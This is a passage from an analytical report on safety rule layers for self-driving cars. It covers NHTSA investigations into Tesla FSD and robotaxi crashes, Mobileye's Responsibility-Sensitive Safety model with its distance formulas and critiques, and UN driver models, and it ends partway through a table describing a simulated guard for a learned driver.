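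The second request, to exceed a cap on sideways acceleration, has a stronger safety argument. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second on a wet road, where its tyres allow at most 5 metres per second squared of acceleration in any direction, and an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead. Ignoring reaction time, braking to a stop takes 22.5 metres. Moving two metres to the side and straightening up takes about 19 metres at the full 5, but 24.5 metres if a rule caps sideways acceleration at 3. Only the harder swerve avoids the obstacle. Waymo's WOD-E2E paper makes a similar point in criticising a score that penalises a car for leaving the road to avoid a crash. A rule could allow harder swerves in emergencies, but software would then have to recognise an emergency.

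### A puddle in the lane

Elluswamy uses the example of a puddle in both the 2025 post and the February 2026 version of *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. Suppose a large puddle covers the right half of the car's lane on a two-lane road. The car can drive through it, stop, or move partly into the oncoming lane.

A rule against crossing the centre line forbids the last option even when the road is empty. An engineer can add an exception for a clear oncoming lane, but then has to define "clear". If the car travels at 10 metres per second and needs four seconds in the other lane, it covers 40 metres. An oncoming car at 15 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time, so the two must start at least 100 metres apart. A margin of two seconds adds 50 metres.

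It is hard to write a rule for when a car should steer around a puddle. A shallow puddle may not justify the detour, but a deep one could hide a pothole, and driving through either could soak somebody on the pavement. The right choice may also depend on whether a cyclist is about to overtake or the lane line is solid. People make such choices without much thought, and a large fleet records many of them. Elluswamy is probably right that learning from these recordings works better than programming every exception.

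His example is less convincing as an argument against a rule layer. The layer only has to block the detour when the car has less than 150 metres of clear road, not decide whether the puddle is worth avoiding, and much the same check works for potholes and parked vans. Such a check could be useful because a network might plan to keep pulling out into oncoming traffic, as PlanT 2.0 could, though nobody has shown that Tesla's network has this fault. The check would fail if the cameras missed a distant car, or if the software treated the hidden road beyond a bend as empty.

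### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA has received reports of the kinds of error that simple traffic rules forbid. In October 2025 it opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were injured and nobody died. All of them involved FSD as a supervised system.

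Most of the reports fall into a few groups, and some describe more than one error:

| Alleged error | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or to stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

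By December 2025 the totals had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). These counts can't be used to calculate an error rate, because many drivers who correct a mistake never file a complaint, and a complaint is an allegation until somebody checks the car's data. Tesla later said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, many of them probably unrelated, and NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to 23 February 2026, as Asianet Newsable reported. In April 2026, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) described continuing scrutiny of the violations and a series of meetings between NHTSA and Tesla.

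A red-light rule forbids the car from entering the junction while the signal for its lane is red. To apply the rule, the software has to find the right signal and read its colour. Some drivers complained that their car failed to detect the signal correctly or displayed the wrong colour. A rule that relied on the same perception would have let those cars enter the junction.

In at least some of the crashes, the car apparently came to a complete stop and then drove into the junction. If its software still classified the light as red, a simple rule against entering on red would have kept the car stopped. But the software may have mistaken another lane's green light for its own, in which case the rule would have let the car go. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests something about the layout or the signals there caused the errors. NHTSA understands that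 Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

NHTSA has asked for data that could distinguish between these explanations. For each crash, it wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and shows how the car classified the signals, signs and markings, whether those classifications were correct, and what the car planned to do.

Driving in an opposing lane is harder to rule out, because a ban would also prevent the detour around the puddle. A check for oncoming traffic wouldn't be enough, since it would allow a car to turn the wrong way into an empty road. A better rule might limit how long the car can stay on the wrong side, because the detour ends after a few seconds, while a car that has turned into the wrong carriageway has no plan to return. This rule would need correct information about lane direction. Some reports describe cars that tried to enter a road despite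 wrong-way signs, but the software may not have recognised the signs.

A working rule would have a clear advantage over the human supervisor, because software can check a plan before the steering wheel moves, while a driver usually finds out about the plan when the car starts to follow it. NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough time to react, because some cars appeared to change into an opposing lane with little notice.

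### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine, one of them fatal. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a recall. It now covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The cars in these crashes were also supervised. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers, so it is not evidence about the single network.

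Tesla already had a safeguard for these conditions. When it began to drop radar in 2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras could no longer see properly. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software missed the problem or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

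A simple rule for poor visibility is to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance you can see. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car at 65 miles per hour needs about 75 metres to stop. If dust cuts the view to 40 metres, the car should slow to about 46 miles per hour.

The arithmetic is easy, but it requires an accurate estimate of visibility. If glare hides a lorry, a rule that checks the planned path against the list of detected objects will find no conflict. This is the clearest case in Tesla's record of a rule layer that probably failed because its input was wrong. Radar might have helped because it works in fog and glare, but no published test shows how many of these nine crashes it would have prevented.

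Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported such crashes because of gaps in the company's data and labelling.

Better detection may not help if the alert is weak. In 2024 Tesla changed the warning for degraded FSD from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why. NHTSA has also asked how Tesla reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real dangers. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

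### Speeding in school zones

On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis, which have no driver to correct their speed, exceed the posted limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the file records no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

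If the videos show what the petitioner claims, a speed cap would be an obvious remedy. To apply it, the software would have to determine that the car was in a school zone and that the lower limit was in force, either from signs and flashing lights or from a map with school hours. The videos alone are unlikely to show whether the software lacked this information or had it and drove too fast anyway.

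The usual argument for keeping up with traffic is weak near a school. A car needs 2.25 times the braking distance at 30 miles per hour that it needs at 20, however fast the vehicles around it are going. Training on human driving may teach a car to speed through school zones, because many people do.

### Robotaxi crashes, with and without a monitor

Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in the summer of 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reports that the service started offering rides without a monitor after tests in December. In September 2026, Tesla added its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, to the commercial service. NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the Cybercab met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

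*Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites an early estimate by Electrek of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate. The estimate divides some 800,000 paid miles by 14 crashes. But several of the crashes happened with no passenger in the car, so it counts crashes from unpaid driving without counting all the unpaid miles. It also includes crashes that other drivers caused.

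Tesla at first withheld descriptions of its Robotaxi crashes as confidential but later released them. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces all 17, which cover July 2025 to March 2026. Every car had a human monitor on board. In seven of the crashes, another road user hit the Tesla while it was stationary or creeping forward. Remote operators caused two more when they took over a stopped car and drove it into a fence or a construction barricade. The others involved a dog, a car reversing out of a parking aisle, a kerb that a Tesla hit after a puncture, and five fixed or parked objects that the automated system drove into.

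Those five objects were a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a wooden pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. A rule requiring a minimum gap around the car would have applied in each case, but it would have worked only if the car had detected the object. It is unclear from Tesla's short descriptions whether it did. Cameras can easily miss a chain or a protruding hitch, and Electrek suspects that radar and ultrasonic sensors could have helped.

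Rules could also have helped when remote operators were driving. Automatic emergency braking might have stopped both cars, since the fence and the barricade were ordinary solid obstacles and the cars hit them at only 8 and 9 miles per hour. Tesla hasn't disclosed whether its emergency brake was active during remote control. By July 2026 Tesla had reported 22 robotaxi crashes, including a third crash under remote control, in Houston, according to ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report*.

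There is much less data on cars without a monitor. EVWire describes two crashes in the filing for mid-June to mid-July 2026, one in Austin and one in Dallas. Nobody was hurt. Both Teslas were stationary when other vehicles hit them, so a rule limiting the Tesla's own driving would have made no difference.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't yet establish how safe the cars are. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage alongside crashes, so the filings alone don't give a crash rate. Even if the cars drove half a million driverless miles without causing a crash, the rule of three would only show, with 95% confidence, that they cause fewer than one crash every 167,000 miles.

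### What Tesla's safety figures measure

Tesla has much more data for supervised driving. Its European application compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features on. Depending on road type, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile and 48% to 59% fewer minor ones. Separating the results by road type is important because highways made up 63% of FSD's North American mileage in 2025 but only 46% of the manual mileage.

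The large differences are reasonable evidence that drivers who use FSD crash less often on the roads where they choose to use it, but not proof that FSD is the cause. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If people switch FSD off in heavy rain or at awkward roadworks, the hardest miles count as manual driving.

Tesla's better-known comparisons with the average American car have further problems. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that Tesla compared Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed with a federal category that includes many milder crashes. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla. The European comparison avoids that problem by using other Teslas as the baseline.

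The senators also object that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of the crash, while NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes over but crashes six seconds later, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that transmits the data.

Tesla's European tests seem more controlled, but they are smaller. Its engineering fleet covered 793,000 miles in eight countries with no collisions that Tesla attributed to FSD's performance. By the rule of three, the true rate of such collisions could still be as high as one in about 264,000 miles, even with engineering drivers at the wheel. Tesla also recorded no safety-critical events in a separate set of more than 230,000 tests at features such as crossings and roundabouts.

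All these results measure the software together with the driver supervising it, so they can't show how safe the software would be on its own. They also don't separate the learned network from the safety functions around it. Tesla reports 74% to 84% fewer emergency-brake activations with FSD than with manual driving, which suggests that FSD gets into fewer situations where a collision is imminent. But the figure doesn't show how many crashes the emergency brake prevented after the network made a mistake. To measure that, Tesla would have to examine each activation and work out, probably in simulation, what would have happened without the brake.

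## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a proposed mathematical limit on driving decisions

Tesla and Wayve distrust rules because nobody can write down how to drive in every situation. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a narrower set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Engineers would write down only the limits that a driving decision must respect, then prove mathematically that a car within those limits never causes a collision. Any software, including a learned model, could do the driving.

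Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, began with the difficulty of proving safety by mileage. They argued that society would accept no more than one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. They estimated that a fleet would have to drive some 30 billion miles to show that it met this limit, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They argued that simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a simulator that correctly predicts how people react to one driving policy may be wrong about how they react to another.

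However, no proof can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. A car boxed in by motorway traffic can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it, and the only sure way to avoid being boxed in is not to drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aimed to guarantee that the car never causes a crash. They took the idea from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and tried to express "reasonable" in numbers.

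### Five rules and the proper response

RSS formalises five rules that most drivers would recognise:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way when somebody else fails to yield.
- Be careful where your view is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

To apply them, the car calculates a safe distance to each nearby vehicle, both lengthways and sideways. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthways, but they are not in danger while each keeps to its lane. If one drifts towards the other, the sideways distance becomes unsafe too, and the drifting car must stop moving sideways. A car following another in the same lane is always too close sideways, so the situation becomes dangerous as soon as the lengthways distance is too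 short, and the following car must brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the required action the "proper response".

At junctions, the proper response depends on who has priority, but a car with priority must still avoid a collision if it can. For example, a car with a green light must brake for a vehicle stuck in the junction if it has room to stop. Where a building or parked van blocks the view, the car must allow for a hidden road user, but it may assume that this road user is moving at a reasonable speed. Without that assumption, a car could never pull out of a side road, because a fast enough vehicle might always be coming.

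The last rule partly addresses the complaint that rules forbid good emergency driving. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, explains that a car under RSS may cross a solid line to avoid a collision. It may not cause another crash to avoid the first, even a milder one. The 2017 definition also caps sideways acceleration during the escape, so the cap's value determines whether the car may make the kind of hard swerve that Tesla wants to allow.

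RSS can serve as a rule layer around a learned driver. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the RSS condition to decide when a fallback controller takes over from an unproven system. The fallback performs the proper response and returns control once the distance is comfortably safe again. Developers can also use single RSS rules, as Patiño Idarraga and colleagues did with the distance rule in their experimental guard.

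### The safe following distance

Suppose that one car follows another and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. The calculation needs six quantities:

- *v*_r and *v*_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars when the braking starts
- ρ, the response time of the rear car
- *a*, the rear car's greatest possible acceleration during the response time
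- *b*_min, the weakest braking the rear car will apply after that
- *b*_max, the hardest braking to expect from the front car

During the response time, the rear car covers *v*_r·ρ + ½·*a*·ρ² and speeds up to *v*_r + *a*·ρ. A car that brakes at a constant rate *b* from speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so the rear car then covers another (*v*_r + *a*·ρ)²/(2·*b*_min). Meanwhile the front car covers *v*_f²/(2·*b*_max). The gap at the start must be at least as large as the difference:

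*d*_min = max{0, *v*_r·ρ + ½·*a*·ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*·ρ)²/(2·*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2·*b*_max)}

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough if the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car, because once the front car is slower, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b*_min = 4 and *b*_max = 8 metres per second squared, the rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres while braking, so the safe distance is about 40 metres, or two seconds of driving. If *b*_min is 6 instead of 4, the rear car brakes to a stop in 36.75 metres and the safe distance falls to 22 metres.

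| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 instead of 4 | 22 m |
| Response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 57 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 instead of 8 | 45 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65 m |

Only the assumptions differ between rows; the road and traffic are the same. A wrong assumption can lead to a crash. Suppose the designer sets *b*_min at 6 and the car follows at 22 metres, but it can brake at only 4 because the road is wet. In the worst case, it hits the stopped vehicle ahead at about 12 metres per second (27 miles per hour). The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes the car brakes at 6 or more.

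Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, since choosing the values means deciding what drivers may expect of each other. Researchers have sometimes chosen values to match existing driving customs. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets *b*_min so that the safe distance roughly matches a German rule of thumb, under which the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. At 100 kilometres per hour, the paper's values give about 48 metres, compared with 50 under the rule. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

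### Why a car that follows the rules never causes a collision

The proof works by induction, which means showing that the car starts out safe and that each safe moment leads to another. For car-following, it goes like this:

1. The car may not start moving in a dangerous situation, so it is safe when it sets off.
2. Two cars can't collide without first getting closer than the safe distance. As long as the gap stays safe, there is no collision.
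3. If the gap becomes unsafe, it was still safe an instant earlier. By the definition of the safe distance, the car can now respond within ρ, brake at *b*_min or harder, and avoid contact even if the front car brakes at *b*_max.
4. The braking ends when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If the car has stopped, it waits until the gap is safe. Either way it is back in a safe situation, and the argument repeats.

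The car therefore needs to check only the current gap. It doesn't have to predict the next minute of traffic, which would be infeasible, or work out whether a move that looks harmless now will make it cause a crash later.

The argument extends to many vehicles because the car can deal with each one separately. Each nearby vehicle may limit the car's acceleration, and if the car obeys the strictest limit, it obeys them all. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for a vehicle behind it. If it did, a car with a fast vehicle behind and a braking one in front would have to accelerate and brake at once. The drawback is that the car relies on the driver behind to keep a safe distance.

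Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there would be no collisions if every road user gave the proper response. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) presents this kind of reasoning as the distinctive feature of RSS, which breaks the broad goal of safety into conditions that software can check.

The proof depends on correct perception. If glare hides a lorry, as may have happened in some of the Tesla crashes, the car cannot calculate the gap to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and require at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensors, because the probabilities of independent misses multiply. If each system misses a dangerous object once in 32,000 hours, and the misses are independent, both will miss in the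 same hour about once in a billion hours. But misses may not be independent, since heavy snow can degrade cameras and lidar together, and two learned detectors can both fail to recognise the same strange object.

Other road users must also stay within the assumed limits. The guarantee fails if the front car slows down faster than *b*_max, for example because it hits something. The self-driving car must also be able to brake at *b*_min, which depends on its brakes, tyres and the road.

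### "Not to blame" and "no crash"

By design, a car that obeys RSS can still be in a crash. In one of the 2017 examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS for hitting them.

In another example, one car follows a second on a motorway, and the second swerves at the last moment to avoid a third that has stopped. To be safe in every such case, a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 10 metres per second squared would have to stay 45 metres behind the car in front, even without any allowance for response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered this distance too long for normal traffic. RSS therefore lets the following car assume that the car ahead is itself keeping a safe distance. If it is not, the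 following car may hit the stopped one without breaking any rule, and nobody is clearly responsible for the collision under RSS.

Critics suggested in 2017 that RSS was a way for manufacturers to avoid liability. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, called this a misunderstanding and pointed to the duty under RSS to avoid crashes that other people start. He also reported that Mobileye had compared RSS with a federal study of 6 million American crashes, 99.4% of which fell into 37 scenarios, and had found no case in which blame under RSS went against common sense. This is reasonable evidence that the rules match ordinary judgements of fault, but it doesn't show how many of the crashes a car with RSS would have avoided.

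The same caution applies to Mobileye's belief, stated in *Implementing the RSS Model*, that cars with RSS would be responsible for accidents at a rate 1,000 times better than human-driven vehicles. That prediction covers only crashes the cars cause, and *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) notes that it is unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow the rules exactly. Even if Tesla's robotaxis had obeyed RSS perfectly, they would probably have avoided few of the crashes in which another road user hit them while they were nearly stationary.

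### Slopes, ice and uncertain brakes

The most detailed criticism of the formula came from a project funded by Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) checked RSS against the physics of real roads. Weast worked for Intel, and the paper aimed to improve the model rather than discard it.

Koopman and colleagues found that the following-distance formula misses some collisions, and they supplied a corrected version. The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, so it misses cases where a rear car with better brakes would hit the front car before they stop. Take two cars at 20 metres per second again, but let the rear car brake at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at only 4. The formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 0.75 metres on the front car during the response time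 and another 1.1 metres before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had assumed in their proof that the rear car brakes less sharply, so their theorem was correct, but a programmer who used the formula alone could miss that condition.

Their larger objection is that the car rarely knows how well it can brake. On a level road, the tyres can slow a car at a rate of at most μ*g*, where μ is the coefficient of friction and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. On a downhill slope at angle θ, the limit falls to *g*(μ cos θ − sin θ), because the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forward. A hill that drops one metre in ten cuts the limit from 6.9 to 5.9 on a surface with μ = 0.7. On ice with μ = 0.1, the same hill cuts the limit from 1 to zero, so the brakes can't slow the car at all.

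Cornering also uses grip. If the tyres can provide 7 metres per second squared of acceleration in total and the car needs 5 to stay in its lane, only 4.9 remains for braking.

Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), with a response time of half a second. The table shows their results for a front car that can brake at 0.7 to 1.0 *g*. Each figure uses the worst values in its range.

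| Braking the rear car can achieve | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.05–0.1 *g* (ice) | 695 m |
| 0.1–0.3 *g* | 338 m |
| 0.3–0.4 *g* | 100 m |
| 0.4–0.5 *g* | 70 m |
| 0.5–0.6 *g* | 52 m |
| 0.6–1.0 *g* | 41 m |
| Over 1 *g* | 17 m |

Always allowing for ice would make a car useless on dry roads, while ignoring ice would be dangerous. Assuming average conditions doesn't help much either, because stopping distance depends on the surface under each tyre during the few seconds of braking. The front car may brake on a cleared strip while the rear car, slightly to one side, slides on ice. Brakes also fade when they overheat or get wet, and the car ahead may have better tyres than its manufacturer fitted.

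Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had accepted in 2017 that wet, icy and snowy roads need different parameters. Using different parameters answers the objection only if the car can tell which kind of road it is on. Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing a car's operating limits into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour" or "steep hill with ice patches". Engineers would prove the safe distance for the worst case within each region. The car would then choose the region from sensor readings, maps, weather reports and general expectations. In near-freezing weather, for example, it would allow for ice on a bridge before detecting any.

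This is a sensible way to organise the problem because it keeps the proof simple and confines all the doubt to the choice of region. But if the car picks the wrong region, the proof no longer applies, and picking the right one is a perception task of the kind that failed in Tesla's poor-visibility crashes.

Later work has extended RSS in other directions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua's *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts it to cars with human drivers, using a new braking profile (how hard the car brakes over time) with the same formal guarantee. *RSS Model Improvement Considering Road Conditions* adjusts the model for the state of the road. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving software that runs outside the car. Response time becomes critical there, because in the 40-metre example each extra tenth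 of a second adds about 3 metres.

### RSS against the driver models in UN rules

Regulators can also define safe driving by describing a reference driver and requiring automated cars to avoid every crash that this driver would avoid. UN Regulation 157, the first international regulation for approving automated driving, took this approach in 2021. It covered lane-keeping on motorways at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compared the regulation's driver models with RSS in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*.

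One of them is a formula for a slower vehicle that cuts in. If the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

TTC > *v*_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where TTC is the time to collision in seconds at present speeds and *v*_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to respond and then assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the car must cope with any cut-in that leaves more than 1.2 seconds, or about 12 metres.

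Unlike the RSS formula, the UN formula does not account for the possibility that the other vehicle will brake. When both cars travel at the same speed, no time to collision can be calculated, so the UN formula requires no action, however small the gap. RSS would require a gap of 22 or 40 metres in the earlier example.

Regulation 157 also contains a model of a "competent and careful" human driver, who takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at up to 7.6 metres per second squared, but only if a collision is less than two seconds away. Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre added their own model, which uses fuzzy logic. It can treat a situation as partly safe, so the simulated driver brakes gently when the risk is slight and harder as it grows.

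Researchers tested driving models on 99 of the most severe cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways. The human drivers had avoided a crash in all of them, so a model that crashed was less careful than real people. The researchers also replayed 243,897 pairs of cars in neighbouring lanes where neither car left its lane, and counted any braking by a model as a false intervention.

| Model | Crashes in 99 cut-ins | False interventions in 243,897 pairs |
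|---|---|---|
| UN cut-in formula | 14 | 0 |
| UN careful driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy model | 0 | 15,782 |

RSS avoided every crash and braked needlessly in only 0.3% of pairs, against 6.5% for the fuzzy model. But the RSS car braked hard when it did brake, in one case slowing by 25 metres per second. The fuzzy model mostly braked gently, closer to what human drivers did. Where the UN models crashed, the real drivers had never braked harder than 3 metres per second squared, because they had anticipated the cut-in and slowed early.

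In a separate set of invented cut-ins, RSS caused collisions, while none of the other models crashed. Suppose a car is passing a much slower vehicle that drifts gradually towards its lane. Drifting at 0.2 metres per second, the slower vehicle needs eight seconds to close a sideways gap of 1.6 metres. A car travelling 50 kilometres per hour faster needs little more than one second to pass from 5 metres behind, so it passes safely if it carries on. The RSS car braked instead, and the two collided.

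RSS also failed to prevent a few crashes at very high speed when the vehicle in front braked much harder than the assumed maximum, *b*_max, of 6 metres per second squared. A larger *b*_max would have prevented these crashes but required longer gaps between vehicles.

The comparison is limited because Mattas and colleagues were testing their own model against its rivals, used one set of RSS parameters without tuning it, and had no actual crashes in their recordings. The collisions caused by braking are still important evidence because they come from the rule's form. It allows only hard braking or no action, so it will sometimes make the car brake when carrying on is safer.

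### Collisions and traffic flow in other simulations

Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested RSS on 6,146 car-following episodes recorded in Shanghai, of which 223 were near-crashes. They added RSS to two standard speed controllers and compared the results with the human drivers' behavior. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe. In most of the near-crashes, a modified form of RSS raised the average shortest time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other.

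These improvements are large, but they are measured against human drivers, so part of the gain may come from the controllers rather than from RSS. One researcher on the paper by Hassanin and colleagues also worked at Intel Labs.

*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a less favourable result for RSS. In a simulation that made dangerous encounters far more common than on real roads, a standard car-following model with RSS as its guard had 8.5 collisions and 92.6 hard-braking interventions per 1,000 kilometres. A guard trained by reinforcement learning had 7.5 collisions and 58.3 interventions. Adjusted to ordinary driving, the collision rates per million kilometres were 8.0 with RSS and 4.8 with the learned guard. The paper attributes most of the difference to collisions with vehicles behind, which the learned guard took into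 account. These figures compare two guards, so they don't show how many collisions RSS prevented.

Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) say that RSS requires considerable following distances, which harm traffic efficiency. If cars 5 metres long travel at 20 metres per second and keep exactly the safe distance, a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour when that distance is 40 metres and 2,670 when it is 22 metres. A car must leave more than the minimum gap, or the slightest braking ahead would create a dangerous situation and trigger the proper response.

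Hassanin and colleagues tried to shorten the gaps by replacing the maximum acceleration *a* with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier. For a car cruising at constant speed, this cuts the 40 metres in the example to 35, not counting the small standstill gap they also added. Average speeds rose and the gaps shrank. But the change weakens the guarantee, because a car that begins to accelerate during the response time will travel farther than the formula allows for.

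### Where RSS stands in 2026

Mobileye still lists RSS among its main technologies. It was running RSS in its automated test fleet by 2019, according to Koopman and colleagues. In May 2026, Mobileye's *AV Safety* page reported that the German certification company TÜV SÜD had certified Mobileye's approach to safety at Level 4. Certification concerns how a company designs and checks its system, so it can't replace crash data from the road. In June, Mobileye announced plans for its own robotaxi business, according to its *Autonomous Driving* page.

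The idea has also entered technical standards, though usually without its numbers. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page cites a 2019 Chinese industry standard that uses RSS as the basis for minimum distances, dangerous situations and proper responses. In the United States, the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846 in 2022. It sets out the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model should consider, such as how hard a car ahead may brake, but it doesn't fix their values, so the choice between 22 and 40 metres remains open.

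UN regulators have preferred reference drivers. Mattas and colleagues argue that a regulation should specify which crashes a car must avoid and let manufacturers decide how. A mandatory following distance could lock every manufacturer into the same mediocre design. They successfully proposed their fuzzy model for an amendment to Regulation 157. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mainly uses the fuzzy model to decide whether a car could have avoided a crash, with RSS as an additional check.

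On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that automated systems must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track tests and real-road trials. Guidance published by GlobalAutoRegs says manufacturers may show this with or without a reference driver, and that no approach is presumed better. A manufacturer can therefore use RSS as part of its safety argument, but it must also justify the parameters it chose.

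## Five safety rules added to a learned driver: a simulation experiment

RSS sets limits that any driving software could obey. In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues published an experiment that tested how much such limits help a learned driver that makes real mistakes. They used TFv6, the successor to TransFuser++. They left the trained model unchanged and added a guard, a small program that checks each command just before it reaches the simulated car.

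TFv6 combines cameras, lidar and radar, and learned from 73 hours of driving by an expert program in CARLA. Its worst failures on Fail2Drive mostly involve something solid in the road ahead. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for LEAD* that TFv6's combined score fell from 98.4 to 12.1 when a wall blocked the road, from 80.6 to 30.0 with unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, and from 93.2 to 50.5 with people walking along the road. TFv6 is a good test case for safety rules because a rule against driving into solid objects is easy to write.

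### Five limits on a command

The guard represents each command as two numbers between −1 and 1. One is throttle minus brake, so 1 means full throttle and −1 means full braking. The other is steering. Each rule limits one of these numbers.

| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the path | A solid object lies on the path the model plans to follow | Cuts the throttle, then brakes if the gap becomes unsafe |
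| Speed limit | The car is too fast for a city street | Reduces the throttle, then brakes mildly |
| Red light | The light is red and the car is running out of room to stop | Brakes towards a full stop |
| Pedestrian | Somebody is in front of the car or about to step there | Slows the car early to give way |
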